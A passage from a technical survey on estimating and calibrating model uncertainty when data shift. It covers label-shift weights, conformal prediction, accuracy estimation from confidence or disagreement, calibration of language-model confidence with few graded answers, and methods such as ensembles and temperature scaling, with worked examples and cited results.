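The model detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. At the clinic, it flags 38% of the unlabelled scans. If a share q of the clinic's patients are ill, then 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.38, so q = 0.4. The share at the hospital was 0.2, so the weights are 0.4/0.2 = 2 for "ill" and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for "healthy".

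Multiplying each class probability by its weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, recalibrates a prediction. A patient with a 50% chance of illness under the old model now has a chance of 2/(2 + 0.75), or 73%. This works only if the old probabilities were calibrated at the hospital. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the same weights can instead be used to retrain the classifier.

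For more than two classes, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, solve the same equations in matrix form, w = C⁻¹μ. C holds the share of labelled cases in each cell of the table, and μ holds the share of new inputs that the model assigns to each class. The method has three conditions:

- Inputs look the same within each class in both places.
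- Every class in the new place also occurs in the old data.
- C has an inverse, which means that the model's predictions distinguish the classes.

The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated for this step, but the estimate gets noisier as the model gets worse. This is because, with two classes, the calculation divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 unlabelled scans from the clinic and a difference of 0.7 between the two rates, the standard error of q is about 2.9 percentage points. If the difference were 0.1, the standard error would be about seven times as large.

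Rare classes cause the same problem. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, which flags 5% of patients in January. Suppose it detects 60% of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. The true rate of pneumonia in January is then 8.3%. But 10,000 labelled scans from the training period contain only about ten cases of pneumonia, so the estimated detection rate of 60% has a standard error of about 15 points. If the detection rate were one standard error higher or lower, the January rate would be 6.6% or 11%.

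*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative that uses the model's full probabilities. It starts from the old class frequencies, corrects every prediction at the clinic, averages the corrected predictions to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. This assumes the model's probabilities are correct, so unlike the matrix method, it depends on calibration. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) turns the counts behind the matrix method into a confidence region for the weights, which is safer than a single estimate when labels are few.

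### Prediction sets when class frequencies change

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use these class weights in weighted conformal prediction. The weight of the new case now depends on its unknown label, so they compute a separate threshold for each candidate label. Average coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α when the weights are exact. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee holds only as the data used to estimate them grow without limit, and only under a further technical condition. They tested the method on wine-quality data, changing the shares of the three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Ordinary conformal sets fell clearly short of the target coverage, and using estimated weights removed most of the shortfall.

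A hospital with enough labels in every class can instead set a separate threshold for each class, which requires no unlabelled data or weights. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so each threshold keeps its coverage whatever the new class frequencies are.

### Checking for label shift

The user can partly test the label-shift assumption. If it holds, the share of scans flagged in the example must lie between 10% and 80%, whatever the mix of ill and healthy patients. The full distribution of the model's scores gives a stricter test, since under the same assumption it must be a mixture of the score distributions for ill and healthy patients at the hospital.

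According to *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), label shift also requires the AUC, the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, to be the same in both places. An unchanged AUC doesn't prove label shift, though, and measuring the AUC directly at the clinic takes labels.

The right estimate depends on which assumption holds. If the clinic differs by covariate shift, and flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be ill as at the hospital, about 29% of the clinic's patients are ill instead of 40%. The patient's estimate should then stay at 50%, and raising it to 73% would make it wrong.

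### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A clinic may only want to know whether the model still works. The simplest estimate of its accuracy is the average confidence on new inputs, but networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, uses old labels to decide how much confidence should count as correct:

1. Compute the model's confidence on held-out labelled examples from the old source. Negative entropy usually works better here than the top probability.
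2. Choose a threshold such that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate.
3. Estimate the error rate in the new place as the share of unlabelled inputs below the same threshold.

If the model gets 100 of 1,000 old scans wrong, the threshold is the confidence level with 100 scans below it. These need not be the same 100 scans the model got wrong. If 18% of the clinic's scans fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

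Garg and colleagues compared estimated and true accuracy on many shifted datasets. The table gives the average absolute difference between the two, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on labelled data from before the shift. The disagreement method is described next.

| Dataset and change | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or redrawn images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
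| ImageNet, blur, noise and similar | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, blur, noise and similar | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 groups of living things, same subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 groups of living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 groups of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC is clearly the best of the three, but its estimates are off by 11 and 18 points in the last two rows, where each class contains kinds of animal or object that were absent from training. Errors that large could hide a failing model. A clinic would also most want a warning about this kind of change in the data.

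Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model with two features, one reliable and one merely correlated with the label, when only that correlation changes. If the range of the reliable feature shrinks instead, ATC overestimates accuracy. ATC therefore assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays roughly the same, which cannot be confirmed from unlabelled inputs.

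### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) trains the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds, then counts how often the two disagree on unlabelled inputs. Two networks that each have error rate e could disagree on between 0 and 2e of the inputs. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to e. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images.

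They attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. When 90% of a large collection of such networks predict "ill" for an input, two random networks disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If the collection is calibrated, 90% of the patients with such inputs really are ill. A random network is then wrong for 10% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, so its error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The two rates match at every level of agreement, so they also match overall.

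If only 70% of such patients at the clinic are ill, the networks still disagree 18% of the time, but their error rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. This is the main point of Kirsch and Gal's (2022) reply, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They call the argument circular because it infers the error rate from calibration on the new data, and checking that calibration requires the labels that the method was supposed to save. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

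Kirsch and Gal also measured calibration for 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on ordinary test images, and was worse overall on a shifted dataset with the same classes. The theory is therefore weakest when disagreement is high or the data has shifted, which is when a user most needs it. Yet error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the theory doesn't explain. Rising disagreement may still be a useful warning, even when the amount of disagreement is a poor estimate of the error rate.

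The results under shift are mixed. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. Disagreement roughly matched the error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when those trained on sketches were tested on photographs. On the Amazon reviews in the table above, disagreement differed from the error by 18 points, probably because both networks started from the same pretrained language model and shared many of its mistakes.

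### When the relation of label to input changes

Suppose doctors at the clinic adopt a new definition of the illness, which reverses a random 10% of the diagnoses but does not change the scans. A model that was 90% accurate is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% accurate. Yet the weights stay at 1, the model flags as many scans as before, and ATC and disagreement give the same estimates, even with a million more scans.

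Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that a method without new labels cannot guarantee both coverage for each disease and prediction sets that are no larger than necessary. Suppose a certain kind of scan has become common at the clinic, and nobody knows whether any of these patients have disease c. If some do, the sets for such scans must often include c to keep 90% coverage for that disease. If none do, including c only makes the sets larger. A method without new labels produces the same sets in both cases, so it either covers the disease too rarely in the first case or makes the sets needlessly large in the second.

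They also measured coverage under real shifts, with a 90% target and thresholds set using only old labels. The first three rows cover recognising human actions from body movements, and the others cover images.

| Change | Average coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Average coverage, one threshold per class | Worst class, one threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 88.1% | 77.2% |
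| New camera angles | 92.4% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 87.5% |
| New dataset and sensor | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.4% | 0.1% |
| Corrupted images | 83.8% | 38.7% | 82.4% | 66.9% |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% | 45.6% | 94.5% | 61.7% |

Under pure label shift, giving each class its own threshold would keep coverage near 90% for every class. Several rows are far from that, so more than the class frequencies had changed. Average coverage also hid poor coverage of individual classes. With one threshold for all classes, average coverage was 98% in the shift from clip art to photographs, but one class had only 19%. For new people, Han and colleagues also tried weighted conformal prediction, which raised coverage for many classes but did not bring them all close to the target.

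Gradual change is manageable if labels keep arriving after deployment. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives older calibration examples smaller weights, fixed in advance, such as 0.99 for the latest example, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on. With a long history, these weights give an effective sample size of 199. The paper proves that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of how much each old example's distribution differs from today's. If no event's probability changes by more than 0.0001 from one example to the next, coverage with these weights falls by at most two percentage points. The result covers changes of all three kinds, and if nothing has changed, the full guarantee remains. But an abrupt change makes the bound useless until enough new labels have come in.

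### How many new labels a check takes

Checking overall coverage takes few labels if coverage has dropped a lot. The clinic draws scans at random, gets confirmed diagnoses for them and counts how many prediction sets contain the confirmed diagnosis. The table shows roughly how many labels give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% coverage, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| True coverage at the clinic | New labels |
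|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |

The same figures apply to a model whose accuracy used to be 90%. Prediction-powered inference can use unlabelled scans to reduce the number of labels needed, because the labelled and unlabelled scans now both come from the clinic. If the model's confidence has a correlation of 0.5 with whether it is correct, about 190 labels give the same precision as 250 would alone. A biased ATC estimate can also be used here without biasing the result.

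Guaranteeing coverage for every class takes far more labels. Han and colleagues set a new threshold for each class from new labels so that, with a chosen confidence, all classes reach their target coverage at once. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, each class needs at least 74 labels to get a finite threshold, or 4,440 labels in total. With 79 labels per class, the prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds set on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large.

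Thresholds set from a small number of new labels can be worse than those set from the old data. In the test with new people, ordinary class thresholds from 19 new labels per class gave the weakest tenth of classes an average coverage of 75.7%, compared with 79.3% for thresholds from the old data. It took about 42 new labels per class to do better than the old data.

These counts are based on the assumption that the clinic can choose how many cases of each class to label. If cases are drawn at random, the rare classes are the last to get enough labels. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest, and drew enough labels to average 91 per class, the number each class needs. An average of 59% of the classes still had no finite threshold.

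## Estimating a language model's confidence from few graded answers

A hospital whose staff question a language model may collect thousands of prompts a week but hardly any graded answers. A label here is a judgement that a written answer is right or wrong. Making that judgement may take a doctor ten minutes, and a second doctor may disagree. Free-form answers have no fixed list of classes, so most methods for this problem estimate only the probability that each answer is correct.

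Grading is difficult even when a reference answer is available. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) compared automatic graders with human graders on five subjects from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. When the automatic grader searched each response for the reference answer, its accuracy figures differed from the human graders' by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The average difference was 8.7 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the response with the reference answer, and 4.5 points when GPT-4 did. Grades with errors this large are too inaccurate to verify a calibration error of two or three points.

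### Signals that need no grades

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability, and the average of these probabilities can serve as a confidence score. Self-consistency measures how often the model gives the same answer when the user runs a prompt several times. Semantic entropy groups these repeated answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If four of five answers are "Canberra" and one is "Sydney", the entropy is 0.50, and if all five match it is zero. The user can also prompt the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

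None of these measures is the probability that an answer is right. Token probability depends on wording, because the probability of one answer is split between "NYC" and "New York City". Agreement is low when a question has many right answers, such as "Name a river in France". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that this effect is stronger in larger models, which alternate among more of the correct answers.

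Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured several signals on nine open models that reason at length before answering. The AUC here compares the scores of correct answers with those of wrong ones.

| Signal | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, general questions | AUC, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
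| Token probability | 10.2% | 29.3% | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 13.5% | 40.1% | 0.64 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 3.7% | 14.4% | 0.84 |

Agreement is clearly the best of the three, but its error is four times as large on general questions as on mathematics. An agreement of 90% might mean 92% accuracy on one task and 70% on another, and we can only tell which applies by using graded answers from the task itself.

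Semantic entropy has a similar limit, because a model that has learned a popular myth repeats it every time, so its answers have low entropy even though they are wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on the model's internal states.

### Learning confidence from graded answers

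Kapoor and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion weights to predict whether an answer is correct. They collected about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets and held out 2,000 for temperature scaling. The simplest version trained a small network, called a probe, on the model's final internal state. The version that did best on free-form questions also trained a small set of weights added to the model, and its prompt asked in words whether the proposed answer was correct. Penalizing drift from the original model cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%.

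About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the signals that need no training, and were almost as useful as 20,000. Adding more kept helping, but only slightly after about 5,000. The smallest training set had 200 graded answers.

The models learned, in part, which questions are hard. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong ones but kept the grades, the resulting estimates were still about as good as the probe's, though much worse than the full method's. The method also didn't depend on a model assessing its own answers, since Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. One trained estimator can therefore serve several models.

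It transfers less well to new tasks. On 62 programming problems, a kind of task absent from the training data, the ranking improved for all three models tested, but the calibration error rose for two of them, from 41% to 46% and from 53% to 56%. (The ranking result for LLaMA-2 7B means little, because that model solved only two of the problems.)

Newer work gets more from each grade by first training on agreement, which requires no grading. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, trained models to predict their own agreement rate on more than 560,000 questions, then continued with correctness labels for 1,000 of them. This gave about 98% of the performance achieved with correctness labels for every question. However, each correctness label is the share of 20 sampled answers that match a known reference, so someone grading by hand without references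 could have to make up to 20,000 judgements.

### Learning from pairs of ungraded answers

Zollo and colleagues do without grades altogether, and with only two answers per prompt:

1. For each ungraded prompt, sample two answers and record whether they agree.
2. Compute a score for the first answer, such as its token probability or the output of a classifier trained to predict agreement.
3. On prompts that played no part in training the score, use isotonic regression to fit a curve from score to agreement.
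4. In use, generate one answer and read its confidence off the curve.

A single pair of answers gives little information about its prompt, but pairs with similar scores can be pooled. If 100 answers have a token probability of about 0.95 and 70 of them agree with the second answer to the same prompt, the curve's value there is 0.7.

With 400 prompts, this reduced the average calibration error of token probabilities from 19.7% to 6.9%. A similar two-stage method fitted to correctness grades for the same number of prompts reached 5.1%, so using 400 grades lowered the error by less than two percentage points. The classifier version had a slightly higher error, 8.3%, but ranked answers better. Its error roughly doubled without the separate prompts in step 3, since calibrating on training data usually increases error.

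The method's guarantee applies to agreement between answers instead of correctness, and it is weak. The bound shrinks like n^(−1/6) × √(ln n), which is still about 0.9 at 400 prompts if we ignore constants. The remaining error is the gap between how often answers agree and how often they are right, and we can't measure this gap using ungraded prompts alone, however many we have. Moving between tasks is also risky. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the token-probability curve on one mathematics dataset and used it on another, the calibration error was 14.0%, worse than the 10.1% of the raw probabilities.

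### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss in this pretraining is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, and pretrained models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later fine-tuning makes them more helpful but overconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the first model to correct the second:

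1. Give both models the same ungraded multiple-choice questions and record their probabilities for the options.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models choose the same option.
3. Find the temperature τ that brings the fine-tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's, by minimising the average of Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ(τ)). Here p comes from the pretrained model and q from the fine-tuned one.
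4. Use τ for all later questions.

Step 2 matters because the pretrained model's confidence is in its own choice, which may differ from the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the fine-tuned model is right 60% of the time and the pretrained model 25%. Copying the pretrained model's confidence would make the fine-tuned model underconfident by 35 points on these questions, or 7 points overall. Disagreements also raise the temperature. Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the fine-tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability (25% with four options). This is true for two options but not always for four, because the models may still agree that two of the four are implausible.

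The table shows calibration error averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject.

| Fine-tuned model | Uncorrected | Matched to pretrained model | Temperature fitted to true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

Calibrating without labels may have worked as well as calibrating with them because the validation sets were small, and because the pretrained model gives a probability for every answer option, whereas a label only identifies the right one. The pretrained model can come from a different family than the model being calibrated. For example, using Gemma-3-12B reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

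Confidence is harder to estimate for free-form answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the fine-tuned model's answer into the pretrained model and uses the average probability the pretrained model gives the answer's tokens as the confidence estimate. These are the calibration errors for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Scored by pretrained model | Temperature fitted to grades |
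|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU | 10.7% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| WebQuestions | 38.3% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| Natural Questions | 45.3% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| SQuAD | 52.6% | 29.6% | 9.1% |

Grades help a great deal on the last three datasets. Tan and colleagues report that a temperature fitted to one dataset's grades transfers badly, adding 8.9 points of error on average when used on another, while a version of their own method that uses fewer resources showed no increase in error. However, the temperature's average error across the four free-form datasets was about 6% before transfer, so it would be about 15% afterwards, which is still lower than the roughly 20% for their method.

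The approach seems to fail on long reasoning. Zollo and colleagues used the pretrained versions of five Qwen3 reasoning models to score the reasoning models' responses, and got much worse results than with agreement. For the smallest model the AUC was below 0.5, so the pretrained version tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones.

### Guarantees from about a hundred grades

Some users need a limit on errors more than a probability. Conformal factuality is one way to set such a limit for long answers. As *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes it, the method splits an answer into claims, gives each a risk score, and keeps those below a threshold calibrated on graded answers. But deleting a claim can leave later ones without support. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples whole answers that meet the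 threshold, with an option to abstain, and reports more useful answers at the same factuality level, especially when claims depend on each other.

For short answers, the system can show answers whose confidence is above a threshold and withhold the rest. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) bounds the share of all questions that the system answers confidently and wrongly, and points out that always abstaining satisfies the bound. This share can be low even when many of the answers shown are wrong. For example, a system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong has a rate of only 5%.

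In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) studies the stricter quantity, the error rate among the answers shown. The experiments tested seven open models with up to 8 billion weights on grade-school mathematics problems, using 67 to 158 graded problems for calibration. The standard procedure tests up to 20 thresholds and has to correct for running that many tests. To guarantee at most 10% errors with 90% confidence, it needs at least 51 graded answers above the threshold, even if all of them are correct. If 5% of the answers above the threshold are wrong, it needs about 195.

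With so few grades, the procedure usually found no threshold it could guarantee. For 15 of 21 combinations of model and signal, it found one in at most 10% of calibration draws when the target error rate was three quarters of the model's own. A better procedure fixes the thresholds in advance and tests them in order, starting with the smallest set of answers that could pass. This raised the average share of answers shown from 5% to 16%.

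When a procedure rarely issues a threshold, "90% confidence" can give the user much less assurance than it suggests, because the 90% covers all calibration draws, including those that end in abstention. In one simulation with 78 graded problems, the standard procedure issued a threshold in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. The misses were mostly small, with a median error rate 4% to 12% above the target in nearly every setting.

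*IntroConformal* (2026) reports more optimistic results from calibration sets of 50 to 400 examples, for models that answer questions about images and documents. Abstention stopped falling at about 200 examples. However, the guarantee allowed a risk of 17%, and a stricter target would need far more grades.

### Errors that look like confidence

Every signal based on agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake each time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors are at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones, and that four common kinds of detector do badly on them. For semantic entropy, the AUC was 0.46 on consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. Adding a probe on a second model's internal states helped.

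Reasoning makes the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with the same weights and reasoning mode on or off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincided. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, the rate for the 8-billion-weight model rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also leaves fewer wrong answers, so the two modes' errors could have come from different questions, but the rise remained when Althoubi kept only questions that both modes often got wrong.

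In the same model, a higher probability on the final answer predicted that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on. A calibration curve fitted with reasoning off may therefore slope the wrong way once reasoning is switched on.

Grading reveals a model's consistent errors only if the grader doesn't share them. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 500 questions and 100 of these are wrong. A machine grader without reference answers makes the same mistake on 80 of the 100 and marks them correct. The unanimous answers then appear to be 96% correct instead of 80%. A curve fitted to these grades gives them a confidence of 0.96, and checking the curve against more grades from the same machine doesn't reveal the error.

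This happens in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's own answers to judge the others, and found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. Adding a second machine grader helps little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, even though the two kinds of judge work differently. Reference answers help much more because the grader then only has to compare two texts, but a person has to supply them.

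### Dividing 300 grades

Few of these papers start with only a few hundred human grades to cover everything. Their results suggest using ungraded prompts to build the score and keeping most of the grades for checking it:

1. Build the confidence score from ungraded prompts, for example with the two-answer method.
2. Draw 300 other prompts at random from real use. Keep one answer to each, produced exactly as the finished system will produce it.
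3. Have people grade the answers without seeing the scores, and have a second person regrade 50 to measure how often graders disagree.
4. Use 100 grades to fit a curve with one or two parameters from score to probability, and to choose the threshold for showing an answer.
5. Use the other 200 once, to check both.

At 80% accuracy, a user can estimate the gap between average confidence and accuracy from the 200 grades with a standard error of about three points. The same grades can also support a guarantee, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of the answers shown are wrong. With a single threshold chosen beforehand, 22 correct answers out of 22 are enough, while testing 20 thresholds requires 51 out of 51. If the system would show 100 of the 200 answers, the test allows up to five errors. A system with a true error rate of 3% passes this test 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% passes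 62% of the time. A user whose system fails can't try another threshold on the same 200 grades without correcting for the extra attempt.

Counting errors separately among the answers on which repeated samples agree is useful, because overconfidence from consistent errors will show up there first. Machine grades on further prompts can make the estimates more precise if the human grades correct the machine grades' bias, as in prediction-powered inference. With 1,000 grades or more, training the model to predict whether its answers are correct is a realistic alternative to fitting a simple curve.

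The second step rules out some common shortcuts. If the finished system generates 32 answers and shows the one with the highest score, grades for single answers don't apply to it. Balaji found error rates 12% to 52% above the target in three of four such cases, because the selection favours wrong answers with high scores. When Balaji reused thresholds on a harder set of problems, the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases, so answers need to be graded again for each new use.

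## Comparing with methods that change only the model

A user with 300 labels could also leave the data as they are and change the model. Five such methods are widely used: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, evidential networks and temperature scaling. Most still need some held-out labels for tuning, and many comparisons omit those labels from the label count.

### Deep ensembles

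To build a deep ensemble, the user trains several networks on the same labels from different random starting weights. For classification, the ensemble's forecast is the average of the networks' probabilities. For a numerical answer, each network outputs a mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x), and training minimises the average of

(y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ ln σ²(x).

The first term penalises an error less where the predicted variance is large, and the second penalises large variances. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the networks' noise variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five networks predict £340,000, £345,000, £350,000, £355,000 and £360,000 for a house, each with a noise standard deviation of £20,000. The means have a standard deviation of about £7,100, so the total standard deviation is √(20,000² + 7,100²), or about £21,200. If errors follow a bell curve,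 the 90% interval is £350,000 ± £35,000.

Training five networks and predicting with them takes five times as much computation as doing so with one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that training them one after another is slow and training them in parallel takes a lot of memory.

The method assumes that disagreement between networks reflects lack of knowledge. If every training run ends at nearly the same function, the networks agree even where they are all wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) gives an example with ten networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms from two design variables. Measured by coverage, the ensemble understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two. A single dropout network reached full coverage with a tenth as much training, although full coverage can also mean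 that the intervals are too wide.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout switches off each unit of the network with probability p, both in training and at prediction time. It requires one training run and typically 10 to 20 passes per prediction. The spread of the outputs across these passes is the uncertainty estimate.

The weakness is that the dropout rate p largely sets the spread. For an output that adds up contributions wᵢxᵢ, rescaled to keep the average unchanged, the variance is p/(1 − p) × Σ(wᵢxᵢ)². If 100 equal contributions add up to a house price of £300,000 and p is 0.2, the standard deviation is £15,000. That figure would be the same after training on 100 houses or 10,000, provided the weights were the same. This fits a finding in *NOMU* (2021) that dropout intervals do not narrow at inputs the network was trained on. The network in the crash study learned its dropout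 rates from the data, which reduces this problem. A user who instead picks p by checking coverage needs held-out labels.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation gives its bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights a covariance of H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the loss, including the penalty on the weights. The cheapest version covers only the last layer. For a yes-or-no question, let m be the network's log-odds and v = φᵀH⁻¹φ their variance, where φ is the input's features. Averaging over the weights then gives a probability of about

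1 / (1 + exp(−m/√(1 + πv/8))).

With m = 2.2, the original network outputs 0.90. If v is 0.1, because the training set has many similar scans, the corrected probability is still 0.90. If v is 8, it falls to 0.75. Far from the training data, m and √v both grow in proportion to the features, so the probability levels off instead of approaching 1, although it can level off at too high a value.

The last-layer version needs no retraining and adds little computation to each prediction. It assumes that the features are good and that a single bell-shaped peak describes the plausible weights. The strength of the penalty determines the width of that peak. In principle, people can set this strength from the training data, but they often tune it on held-out labels.

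*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work in which last-layer Laplace was about as well calibrated as deep ensembles, and describes dropout as inferior to both. The crash study is a counterexample to this ranking of dropout below ensembles.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of C classes. With αₖ = eₖ + 1 and S = Σαₖ, the probability of class k is αₖ/S and the uncertainty is C/S. If the evidence is 8 for "ill" and 0 for "healthy", the probability of illness is 9/10 and the uncertainty is 2/10. Evidence of 80 and 8 gives the same probability, 81/90, but an uncertainty of 2/90. The method needs one training run and one forward pass per prediction.

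A label specifies a class but not an amount of evidence. Both outputs above give the label "ill" a probability of 0.9, so a loss that depends only on this probability can't distinguish them. Other losses add terms that favour more or less evidence, so the total evidence depends partly on how the user weights those terms. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 result that networks with different evidential uncertainties can have identical training losses.

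### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling replaces each class probability pₖ with pₖ^(1/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With τ = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The user picks the τ with the best logarithmic score on held-out labels. Choosing τ takes seconds, and the scaling adds almost no computation to each prediction and never changes the predicted class.

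The method applies the same τ to every input, so if a network is overconfident on chest scans from one machine and underconfident on those from another, it cannot correct both errors. It also needs labelled data held out from training. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, tried fitting τ on the training set instead, altering the images in several ways, but got no satisfactory results.

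| Method | Labels besides those for training | Training runs | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of K networks | none, apart from ordinary tuning | K | K |
| Monte Carlo dropout | some, if p is tuned | 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Last-layer Laplace | often some, for the penalty | 1, plus the curvature | 1 |
| Evidential network | some, to weight the loss terms | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | always some, from about 50 | 1 | 1 |

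### Calibration with few labels

Small training sets make most of these methods less reliable. *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (2021) tested seven uncertainty methods on reduced versions of two image datasets and found that most were miscalibrated when the training set was small.

Rahaman and Thiery studied ensembles trained on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. They also used mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. The Brier scores here sum the squared errors over all ten classes.

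| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 63.7% | 20.7% | 0.556 |
| One network, mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% | 0.463 |
| 30 networks, mixup | 70.7% | 13.9% | 0.431 |
| 30 networks, mixup, temperature scaling | 69.9% | 3.3% | 0.414 |

Averaging 30 networks made the predictions more accurate but doubled the calibration error. Most of the increase was already present with four networks, which had a calibration error of 12.4%. The method in the last row splits the same 1,000 labels into 950 for training and 50 for setting the temperature. Its calibration error varied with the choice of those 50 labels, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

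Averaging makes forecasts less confident, which helps only if the networks are overconfident. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and two networks each rely on a different sign that points to the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, independently of the other. Each network gives a probability of illness of 0.9 or 0.1 and is perfectly calibrated. They agree in 82% of cases, and in those cases they are right 98.8% of the time, but their average confidence is still 90%.

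Rahaman and Thiery prove a general version. They measure overconfidence as E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)], which is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. For an average with weights wᵢ, it equals the weighted average of the networks' own values minus

Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²].

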